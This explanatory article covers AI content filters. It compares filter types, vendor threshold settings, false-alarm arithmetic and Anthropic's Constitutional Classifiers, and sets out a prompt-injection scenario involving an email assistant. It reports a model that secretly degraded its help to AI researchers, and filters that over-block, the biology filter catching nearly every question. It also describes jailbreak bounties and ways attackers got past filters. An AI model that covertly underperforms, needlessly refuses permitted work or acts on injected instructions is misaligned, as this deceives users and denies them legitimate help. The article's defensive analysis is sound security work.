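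Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still producing it, so a filter that waits for the end acts after the user has read most of the text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to handle this. By default, Amazon's filter scans each piece of the answer before releasing it, which adds a delay. Alternatively, it can send each piece immediately and scan in the background. This avoids the delay, but the user may see some harmful text before the filter cuts off the rest. The filter also can't mask sensitive information in this mode.

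More frequent checks catch problems sooner but require more computation. Amazon's Bedrock service checks agents' answers every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A 2,000-character answer would therefore need about 40 checks, compared with four at an interval of 500. *PGuard* (2026) identifies these repeated runs as the main problem with using a separate model to filter an answer in progress.

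Filters also tend to be less accurate on unfinished text. Researchers often measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect filter scores 1. In tests reported in *ADTGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.92 on complete answers and 0.85 on partial ones during generation on one dataset, and 0.84 and 0.74 on another.

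Some newer filters are designed to reduce that loss. *SentGuard* (2026) describes one that holds text in a short buffer and checks it sentence by sentence, because a few tokens may mean little by themselves. The filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) scores the answer so far at every token. It uses a "debounced" trigger, a type that generally ignores a single brief spike in the score.

### What happens after a flag

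Blocking is the most familiar response, but some filters leave it to the application. Google's Model Armor returns a verdict, and the application that called it has to stop the prompt or answer. If the developer forgets that step, attacks that the filter detects will still get through.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also let customers record detections without blocking anything. Google Cloud recommends starting this way so that a company can see how much of its normal traffic the filter would block. Customers have to turn on logging separately to see the results.

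Some filters rewrite text instead. They may remove a credit card number from a prompt and pass on the rest, or reword the whole prompt to break up a disguised attack. Wong and colleagues cite 60–80% reductions in attack success from rewording methods such as translating a prompt into German and back. Rewording is riskier when the exact text matters, as in computer code or a contract.

A filter can also escalate an exchange to a slower filter or a human reviewer, or send the request to a weaker model. The weaker model limits the help an attacker receives but still gives an innocent user an answer. Wong and colleagues propose giving the model a stricter system prompt as the risk score rises, from mild guidance up to an instruction to refuse. This disrupts innocent users less than blocking does, but it relies on the model to follow the stricter prompt.

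### The meaning of "High"

The cloud companies let customers choose a threshold by name, and they use the same names for different things.

| Service | What the levels describe | Effect of choosing "High" |
|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | How confident the filter must be | Flags only near-certain violations |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | How strict the filter is | Blocks anything flagged with low, medium or high confidence |
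| Microsoft Foundry | How severe the content must be | Flags only the most severe content |

The Amazon settings come from AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A company that moved from Amazon to Google and kept every filter on "High" would go from the strictest setting to the most permissive. Microsoft's documentation calls its "High" setting "most restrictive", although that setting flags the least content.

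Microsoft's levels for harmful content measure severity, or how bad a text is, while the other two measure confidence, or how likely the filter estimates it is that a text breaks a rule. A filter can assign high confidence to a mild insult and low confidence to a serious threat.

Google Cloud rates the risk of false positives as very low at its "High" setting and high at "Low and above", but gives no percentages. It suggests starting with "High" for hate speech and harassment and "Medium" for jailbreaks and prompt injection, then testing the filter on prompts known to be safe. This test is necessary because the right threshold depends on the customer's traffic. A filter that works well for a shop might flag a hospital's ordinary questions about drug doses.

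### Rules and statistical tests

The filters that need the least computation compare a text with a list of forbidden words or patterns. They return a match or a simple threat score and add almost no delay. Jaiswal and colleagues note that an attacker can get past such rules by paraphrasing or using synonyms, and that someone has to keep updating the list. The rules also flag innocent text, such as a security trainer's question that quotes a known attack. They work better for data with a fixed form, such as credit card numbers and access keys.

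Another type of filter measures how improbable a text is. It runs the text through a language model, which need not be the one it protects, and calculates the perplexity:

*PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))*

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20; at 1 in 5,000, it would be 5,000. The strings produced by signal-guided attacks have high perplexity compared with ordinary prose. Wong and colleagues point out that this test can also catch some encoded text. It takes one pass through the scoring model and misses any attack in fluent language. It may also flag harmless text to which the scoring model gives a low probability, such as a list of part numbers or a message in a language that was rare in its training data.

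A similarity filter looks for attacks that resemble earlier ones. A small model converts each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter compares the new prompt's embedding *u* with the embedding *v* of each known attack, often using cosine similarity:

*cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)*

The similarity score is close to 1 when the prompt closely resembles an attack in the database, and the filter flags the prompt if any score passes the threshold. This catches many paraphrases that a word list would miss. It takes a moderate amount of computation, which rises with the size of the database. A new kind of attack may resemble nothing in the database, and Jaiswal and colleagues warn that attackers can also write prompts specifically to lower the score.

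### Small trained classifiers

Developers can train a small model on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text to return a probability or a category for each new text. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier of this kind. It checks user prompts for attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations, role-play and encoded text. A separate setting checks documents for hidden instructions.

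Classifiers are cheap enough to run on every prompt. Azure counts each 1,000 characters, or part of that, as one unit, and LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* gives an example price of $0.38 per 1,000 units. At that price, checking ten million prompts of up to 1,000 characters each would cost $3,800.

A classifier can mistake the application's own instructions for an attack, because a system prompt that tells the model it is a banking assistant looks much like an attack that tells it to become a chemistry expert. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* therefore requires developers who call a model through its basic interfaces to mark which part of the input came from the user. The filter checks only the marked text, so if a developer leaves out the marks, it doesn't check for prompt attacks.

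Activation probes read the protected model's internal signals instead of the text. The detector in *ADTGuard* adds 15.6 million parameters to an eight-billion-parameter model and can check an answer as the model produces it. The separate guard models in the same comparison have 4 billion to 12 billion parameters, at least 250 times as many as the detector. The probe can be this small because it builds on the main model's processing of the text. A probe usually needs retraining when the protected model changes.

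All trained classifiers are less reliable on text that differs from their training examples. An unfamiliar language, specialised vocabulary or a new way of disguising an attack may cause a missed detection or a false alarm.

A good classifier can still fail if it receives too little text. Google's Model Armor examines each prompt and answer separately and keeps no record of the conversation, so it can detect a multi-turn jailbreak only if a message looks harmful by itself. It also doesn't decode encoded text, so attacks that use ciphers can get past it. It scans text in PDFs and office documents, but not pictures inside those files.

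### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that checks an exchange against a policy. It can assess context and meaning in more detail than a small classifier, but it usually costs more to run. The policy may come from its training or from whoever is using it.

Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) based on its general-purpose models, has a built-in policy. It can check a prompt alone or an answer together with its prompt. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Qwen3Guard*, it covers 119 languages and labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. The "controversial" label lets a children's app block borderline text that a news archive would allow.

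Other guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy along with the text to be checked. The model returns a decision and its reasoning, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains. A company can change the policy in minutes, without collecting examples and training a new classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for new or subtle harms, where a developer has few examples and can accept a delay. TechInformed reports that OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the model may need too much computing power to be practical for checking everything.

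Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a smaller model, with three billion parameters, that checks both text and images. The user writes the policy as a plain question. According to *Mistral met en open source Shieldstral*, the model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size. A firm that hosts its own language model could afford the hardware to run Shieldstral alongside it.

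Larger guard models don't always catch more harmful content. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 guard models on 79,331 samples of violent, hateful, sexual and other harmful content. A version of Qwen3Guard with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, catching 84% of the harmful samples. Llama Guard with 12 billion parameters and gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion both caught fewer.

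Guard models can fail in the same ways as the models they protect. A persuasive story may make a harmful request look acceptable to both, and a guard model may follow instructions that an attacker has put in the text it screens.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

The benchmark of guard models treats recall as the most important measure, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content. That may be true of any single exchange, but harmless exchanges vastly outnumber attacks on most services, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections.

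Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges and 1 in 10,000 is an attack. The service then sees 1,000 attacks and 9,999,000 harmless exchanges. A filter that catches 95% of attacks finds 950 and misses 50. The table shows the results at two false positive rates.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.05% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 950 | 950 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 99,990 | About 5,000 |
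| Share of flags that are real attacks | 0.9% | 16% |

In general, if *a* is the share of exchanges that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of flags that are real is

*ar / (ar + (1 − a)f)*

When attacks are rare, improving detection hardly changes the share of flags that are real attacks. If the filter caught every attack but still had a 1% false positive rate, only 1% of its flags would be real. For half of the flags to be real at the original detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one harmless exchange in 10,500.

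These numbers affect what a company can sensibly do with a flag. At two minutes per flag, reviewers would need nearly 3,400 hours for the filter with the 1% rate and about 200 for the filter with the 0.05% rate. Automatic blocking avoids that work, but at the 1% rate it would turn away about 100,000 innocent requests to stop 950 attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm, so a company might accept it to block help with a biological weapon but not to block rude language.

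The same filter would score much better on a test set in which half the examples were attacks. At the 1% false positive rate, 99% of its flags would be correct and its F1 score would be 0.97, compared with about 0.02 on the service in the example. A buyer therefore needs to know the false positive rate on ordinary traffic as well as the benchmark score.

### Why stacked filters may share blind spots

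Companies often use several filters together. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks and the service blocks an exchange if either one flags it. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 0.25% of attacks, which is two or three of the 1,000 in the example. If they missed exactly the same attacks, the second filter would catch nothing new and 50 would still get through.

Real filters usually fall somewhere between those extremes. The chance that both miss an attack is

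*P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)*

Two filters used in sequence can let through more attacks than their separate miss rates suggest, because the first removes the easy attacks and leaves harder ones for the second. Suppose filters A and B each miss 5% of attacks when tested alone. If B misses 60% of the attacks that get past A, then 30 of every 1,000 attacks get past both. That is twelve times the 2.5 expected if B still missed only 5%.

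Adding a filter this way also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges and their mistakes are unrelated, together they flag almost 2%, or nearly 200,000 in the example. A company can reduce this number by using the filters in sequence, so that one that needs little computing power checks everything and a more accurate one checks only what the first flagged. If the second filter also caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless exchanges, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, about 900 attacks and 1,000 harmless exchanges would remain flagged, so nearly half of the flagged exchanges would be attacks. The service would miss almost 100 attacks instead of 50, but it would run the more compute-intensive filter on only about 1% of its traffic.

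This arrangement also works less well when the two filters make the same mistakes. Both may flag a nurse's question about overdoses for the same reason, so the second filter may clear fewer false alarms than you would expect from its overall error rate.

Filters are more likely to complement each other if they examine different things. A word list and a similarity filter built from the same public collection of jailbreaks will probably both miss a new one. Two guard models that read one message at a time will both have trouble with an attack that builds gradually over several turns. An input filter and an output filter have a better chance of catching different attacks, because a disguised prompt may still produce a recognizably harmful answer, although an attacker can try to disguise the answer too.

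OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses "defense in depth" for a combination of model training, isolated environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. An attack that gets past a filter may still fail because the model refuses it or someone notices it later.

### Five lightweight defences on small models

Jaiswal and colleagues compared several of these methods in February 2026. Their study covers ten open-weight models with one to seven billion parameters, small enough for a university or small company to run. They first tested all ten models with injection prompts and six with jailbreak prompts, without added defences.

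Four of the ten models failed some of the injection tests. Qwen3 1.7B failed 71% of them, Gemma 3 1B 63%, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B 34% and Llama 3.2 1B 31%. The other six had no failures, but two of them, Phi-3 and Mistral, often returned an empty response, which counted as safe although it gave the user no information.

The researchers then tested each of five defences on six of the models, using 74 new prompts that were longer and more elaborate, for a total of 2,220 tests. One defence filtered inputs by words and patterns, and another compared prompts with known attacks. A third added safety instructions to the system prompt. A fourth, voting, generated several answers and chose one according to whether most of them were safe. The last, which the researchers called self-defence, had a second model judge each answer before the user received it.

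| Defence | Reported attack success | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word and pattern filter | About 42% on Llama 3.2 3B and over 30% on Gemma 3 1B | Very low |
| Similarity to known attacks | About 25–30% on the larger models | Moderate |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | Near zero on two models, about 39% on Llama 3.2 3B | Very low |
| Voting | About 13–15% on Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Three to five times as much computation |
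| Second model judging the answer | Zero on two models, about 9.5% on Llama 3.2 1B | Up to twice the response time |

The second model gave the best results on all six models, and attacks succeeded less than half as often as with the word and pattern filter. This fits the evidence that attacks written in ordinary language are easier to catch in the answer than in the prompt.

Jaiswal and colleagues conclude instead that a model's built-in refusals are more robust than external filters, but their design doesn't support this. Their "self-defence" method used a separate DeepSeek-R1 model to judge the answers, so it was an external output filter. The comparison is better evidence for checking answers with a capable model than for relying on the original model to refuse.

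The study also can't show how much any defence helped, because the researchers didn't run the 74 harder prompts without defences. Llama 3.2 3B failed none of the original injection tests but about 42% of the later tests with the word and pattern filter in place. The filter almost certainly didn't make the model more vulnerable. The later prompts were harder, and many were jailbreaks, which had already worked on this model in 36 of 73 attempts.

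The researchers also did not measure false positives, so a judge that called every answer harmful would have ranked first. Xu and colleagues make the same criticism of other tests, in which a defence can score well by always giving safe but useless answers. A company choosing among the five would need to run them on its own harmless traffic to tell whether the second model was catching attacks or just blocking more of everything.

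## Constitutional Classifiers, a jailbreak filter used in production

Anthropic has published figures on missed attacks, false alarms and compute use for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers filter. The company built the filter to stop its Claude models from helping users with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has since extended the design to cover hacking. Most of the figures come from Anthropic's staff or testers it paid.

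### From written rules to training examples

A classifier needs many labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models write these examples instead of collecting real requests for help with weapons.

The process starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the filter should allow and block. In the chemical-weapons version, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, wrote requests in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals.

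Software then translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the system prompt and applied known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier would see many wordings of the same request. A model also wrote new attacks, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations, based on descriptions of known ones. Finally, the researchers added a large pool of harmless text from contractors.

The list of allowed content is needed to keep false alarms down. If the only chemistry in the training examples were harmful, the classifier might learn to flag all chemistry. Written rules also make the filter easier to update, because developers can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

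### The 2025 version

The first version used two language models, each fine-tuned as a classifier. One read the prompt, and the other read only the answer and estimated after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and submitting 113 reports. No reported jailbreak drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much for a usable product.

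The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues used that result to illustrate why partial protection can still help. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each independent step of a project, the chance of getting ten in a row would be about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard. In the test, more than 30 reports succeeded on one question and only four on another.

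An improved version of the filter had a longer list of allowed content, more varied training data and new thresholds. It blocked over 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model blocked 14% without the filter. The refusal rate on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model with the filter took 23.7% more computing.

The refusal figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The filter tested also covered only chemical weapons. A filter built by the same method with rules for all four kinds of weapon had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic.

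Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bounty programme produced one universal jailbreak against this generation. During the earlier prototype test, a software error let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

### Reading the question and answer together

Some harm can be detected only by reading the question and the answer together. The answer "about twice as much" could be advice on flour or on a poison. A classifier given only the answer can't distinguish the two, and the question alone may look harmless too.

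In the January 2026 redesign, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate checks with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces it, taking the prompt into account each time. The system stores its earlier processing so that it doesn't start again with each batch. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

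Paid testers tried to find universal jailbreaks for eight questions about weapons against both designs. A serious failure was a single attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The separate checks had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000, less than half the rate.

With so few failures, the evidence is weaker than the number of queries suggests. If the two designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The time testers needed also favours the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the separate checks worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

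The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the two separate checks because it used the larger model for everything, whereas the old system had checked answers with a smaller model.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, the researchers built a cascade in which a small classifier checks every exchange and a larger one checks only those the first flags. The small classifier can wrongly flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because a flag only triggers the second check.

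The average cost per exchange is

*C = c₁ + p·c₂*

where *c₁* is the cost of the first check, *c₂* the cost of the second and *p* the share of exchanges that reach the second. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second. If *c₂* is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of using the larger classifier on everything. The first check accounts for about 77% of that total, as Cunningham and colleagues reported.

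The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer model and faster software alone made the larger classifier three times cheaper, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

In testing, the cascade had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier. No attack in the bounty programme worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote, however, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss weaknesses that better-equipped attackers would find.

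According to the formula, halving the compute used by the first check would reduce total compute by 38%, while sending half as many exchanges to the second check would reduce it by about 12%. The researchers therefore looked for a first check that needed almost no compute.

### Reading the model's internal signals

As a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model normally uses them to compute the next token and nothing else. An activation probe reuses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Anthropic uses a linear probe, the simplest kind:

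*pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)*

Here *aₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, *b*. The function *σ* converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets *w* and *b* so that harmful exchanges score high and harmless ones score low.

A probe takes very little computation because it reads activations that the protected model has already computed. In the researchers' example, probing every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

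One odd word can cause a brief spike in the score. To keep such spikes from causing false alarms, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens during training, before converting them to probabilities. In use, the filter keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. This requires storing only one number between tokens, and the average triggers a flag only if the signs of harm persist or are very strong.

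Another problem is that each training label describes a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat those sentences as suspicious, even though they could also begin a harmless exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest. The probe then received little penalty for scoring a harmless opening low, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

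On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as good as the large one. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so attackers could not adapt to the probe.

Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the large classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what they examine.

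Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal signals. This is plausible, but the published tests don't separate this effect from others. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model, and called for more testing against adaptive attackers.

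### The production version

In the final system, a probe checks every exchange as the model answers. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange. The final decision then uses both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's and 45% on the classifier's.

The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Computing cost is relative to the version with separate checks.

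| Version | Computing cost | Serious failures in testing | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs and one-eighth of what the cascade needs. Anthropic estimates that the filter adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

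In December 2025, the researchers measured the refusal rate in a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the filter scored real exchanges without affecting users. The filter sent about 5.5% of exchanges to its second stage and flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or one in 2,000. Because attacks are rare, many of the flagged exchanges may be harmless even at this low rate.

Anthropic describes the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction, but the two figures come from different measurements. In the researchers' comparison, the version with separate checks already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final version refused slightly more than the two before it. The redesign's clearest improvement is that it uses much less compute, with no sign that protection suffered.

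The evidence on protection is still limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found one serious failure, after 30 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions with at least half the usual detail. One failure is too few to show that this version is stronger than the exchange classifier or the cascade. The three newer versions together had eight serious failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no stronger than the separate checks, a result at least this good would occur by chance about 5% of the time. That estimate is rough because Anthropic changed the bounties and half of the questions partway through the series.

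The cascade had also survived its bounty programme before outside experts broke it, so 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak doesn't mean none exists.

### Who can use a probe

Only the party that runs the model can use a probe, because an ordinary API returns text, not activations. Customers of a hosted model have to rely on the developer or cloud company to install one.

A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because its weights are fitted to that model's activations. When Anthropic tested a new set of safeguards on two models, it could use the same text classifier for both but had to train a separate probe for each, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.

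Customers can still copy the other parts of the design. The vendor of an email assistant has both the user's request and the model's answer, so it can use a guard model to check them together, and it can run a cheaper classifier first to save money.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses the same two-stage design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic trained the new classifiers on harmful hacking exchanges and on attacks written by automated testers. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these could enable large-scale misuse.

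Earlier filters blocked flagged exchanges. The main change with Fable 5 was that each of Anthropic's apps instead passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable public model, and told the user it had done so. The apps did the same for suspected distillation, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competing model.

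A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so Anthropic could block more requests. It deliberately set the filter to catch many that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". At launch, Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because one session may contain many requests and the new filters covered far more subjects.

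The approach works only if the weaker model can't provide the same dangerous help. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Switching to Opus 4.8 therefore denies an attacker Fable 5's extra ability, but the attacker can still get help with easier tasks. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks despite its safeguards, compared with 5% for Fable 5.

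The filter may also take some time to recognise a harmful task, because the early steps of a long one can look like ordinary programming. In a separate hacking test with no attempt to evade the safeguards, Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns.

Outside testers found the new filter hard but not impossible to beat. In a public bounty on a similar filter protecting Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. The UK's AI Security Institute used automated methods and found a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to complete several steps of a harmful task, but not reliably a whole task.

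Developers who use Fable 5 through the API have to set up the switch themselves. Otherwise, the API returns a refusal and a reason when a request is flagged. If the vendor of an email assistant overlooked this, its users would get no answer to such a request, while people using Anthropic's own apps would get an answer from Opus.

### Changes since the launch

At first, if Fable 5 detected a request to help develop advanced language models, Anthropic's system could make its help less effective without telling the user. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that, after an outcry, the company apologised and replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Customers can't judge a model's work properly if the provider may secretly weaken it, or if a router secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

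Switching between models makes independent testing harder, even when the switch is visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

The bypass that Amazon reported in June led to a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's tests had found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report, so by the company's own account, the bypass gave attackers little new.

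Anthropic later published more detail on what its cyber classifiers should block. They should always block requests with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as developing attacks to test a client's network, until the company has better ways to identify trusted users. Anthropic allows much of the lower-risk work but still blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin. The classifiers should allow debugging and secure coding, and Anthropic treats any blocks there as likely false alarms.

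The biology filter was even broader at first and blocked almost every question on the subject. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that switches caused by biology questions fell by about 85% in testing. Users can now get more help with things like lab results and symptoms. Fable 5 still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it isn't yet suitable for professional drug development.

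Anthropic released the August update on its own services first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Customers who bought the same model through those companies could therefore have an older filter for a time.

The current rules apply to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Flagged requests about biology, chemistry or the development of advanced language models go to the newer Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning and provides no replacement answer. Classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also block some high-risk requests and send others to a less capable model.

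To make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive, Anthropic now charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any answer, including those flagged for biology or distillation. It says these are among the categories with the fewest false alarms, but it may also charge customers whose requests the filter wrongly flags.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. A security newsletter in the employee's inbox could therefore make the email assistant switch models, even though the employee asked only for a flight number. But these classifiers look for dangerous subjects, so they would probably let through a stranger's email that asks the assistant to forward the sales figures.

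## Filters that look for injected instructions

To recognise an injected request for sales figures, a filter has to determine who wrote it and whether the user wanted the assistant to act on it.

### Why the wording is not enough

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as instructions in outside content that influence an agent even though their source has no legitimate right to direct it. The sender of an email sometimes has that right. For example, if an employee tells an assistant to follow the instructions in the finance director's latest email, and the director asks for the sales figures, that request is a legitimate task.

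*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies attacks by the user's task and the surrounding system as well as by the injected instruction. Tracking which text came from outside is enough to decide many cases, but when an insider writes the instruction or the system mislabels its source, a filter has to judge the instruction itself.

Some cases are hard even for people to classify. Wang and colleagues mention web pages that exaggerate a product's merits to influence a search assistant. Such a page may contain no instruction, so it is hard to say whether it is advertising or prompt injection.

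To compare the available filters, suppose an employee asks an assistant only to find the flight number in a travel itinerary and forward it to the employee's partner. An attacker has taken over the travel agency's email account and added a paragraph to the itinerary, which still has the correct flight number. The paragraph contains a polite request for the company's latest sales figures, supposedly to renew a corporate discount, and an outside address.

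### Scanning what the agent reads

Detectors are the easiest defence to add, because they require no change to the model or the agent. A detector sits between the agent's tools and the model, scores each piece of retrieved text and drops any that scores above a threshold.

The simplest detectors look for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases, because running trained detectors on that many pages would have taken too much computation. Most such phrases tell a model to disregard its instructions or take on a new role. The travel agency's email does neither, so a phrase list would probably miss it.

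A small trained classifier recognises more wordings but still examines the text in isolation. A courteous business email containing an injected request resembles much of the employee's other mail, so a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag many messages from real customers and suppliers.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives an example of this problem from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated agent tasks. A detector blocked a harmless confirmation message. When the researchers set its threshold to keep false positives rare, it let almost every injected text through. Yet PIGuard, a publicly released detector, caught nearly every injection at the same false positive rate on BIPIA, an older benchmark that includes emails. A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score could find that it performs much worse on agent tasks.

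A guard model can check the email against the employee's request, and may detect that sales figures have nothing to do with a flight number. But such a detector takes about a second per item, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), so many systems use it only as the second stage of a cascade. If the fast first filter passes the travel agency's email, the guard model never checks it.

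Activation probes are an attractive choice for the first stage, and earlier researchers reported AUROC scores of 0.93 to 0.98 for probes on agents. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random injected example above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. But *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* shows that simple statistics about a conversation, mainly how far it had progressed, scored 0.91 to 0.98 in the usual kind of test without using the content of the text. A probe with a high score may therefore have learned where researchers tend to place injections, while a real injection could arrive at any point in a conversation.

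### Removing the instruction and keeping the rest

If a filter drops a travel agency's whole email because it contains an injected instruction, it stops the attack, but the assistant loses the flight number. Most defences work at roughly this level, treating a message as a single unit. Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only six describe defences that locate an injection within a message, and eight describe defences that reject the agent's entire context when they detect one.

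A cleaning filter is meant to remove only the injected instruction. In the travel agency's email, it would look for sentences that tell the reader to do something. It should find and remove the request for sales figures, but it may also remove the airline's advice to check in online and bring a passport. Losing that advice does no harm if the employee wants only the flight number, but it would delete the answer if the employee had asked what to do before the trip.

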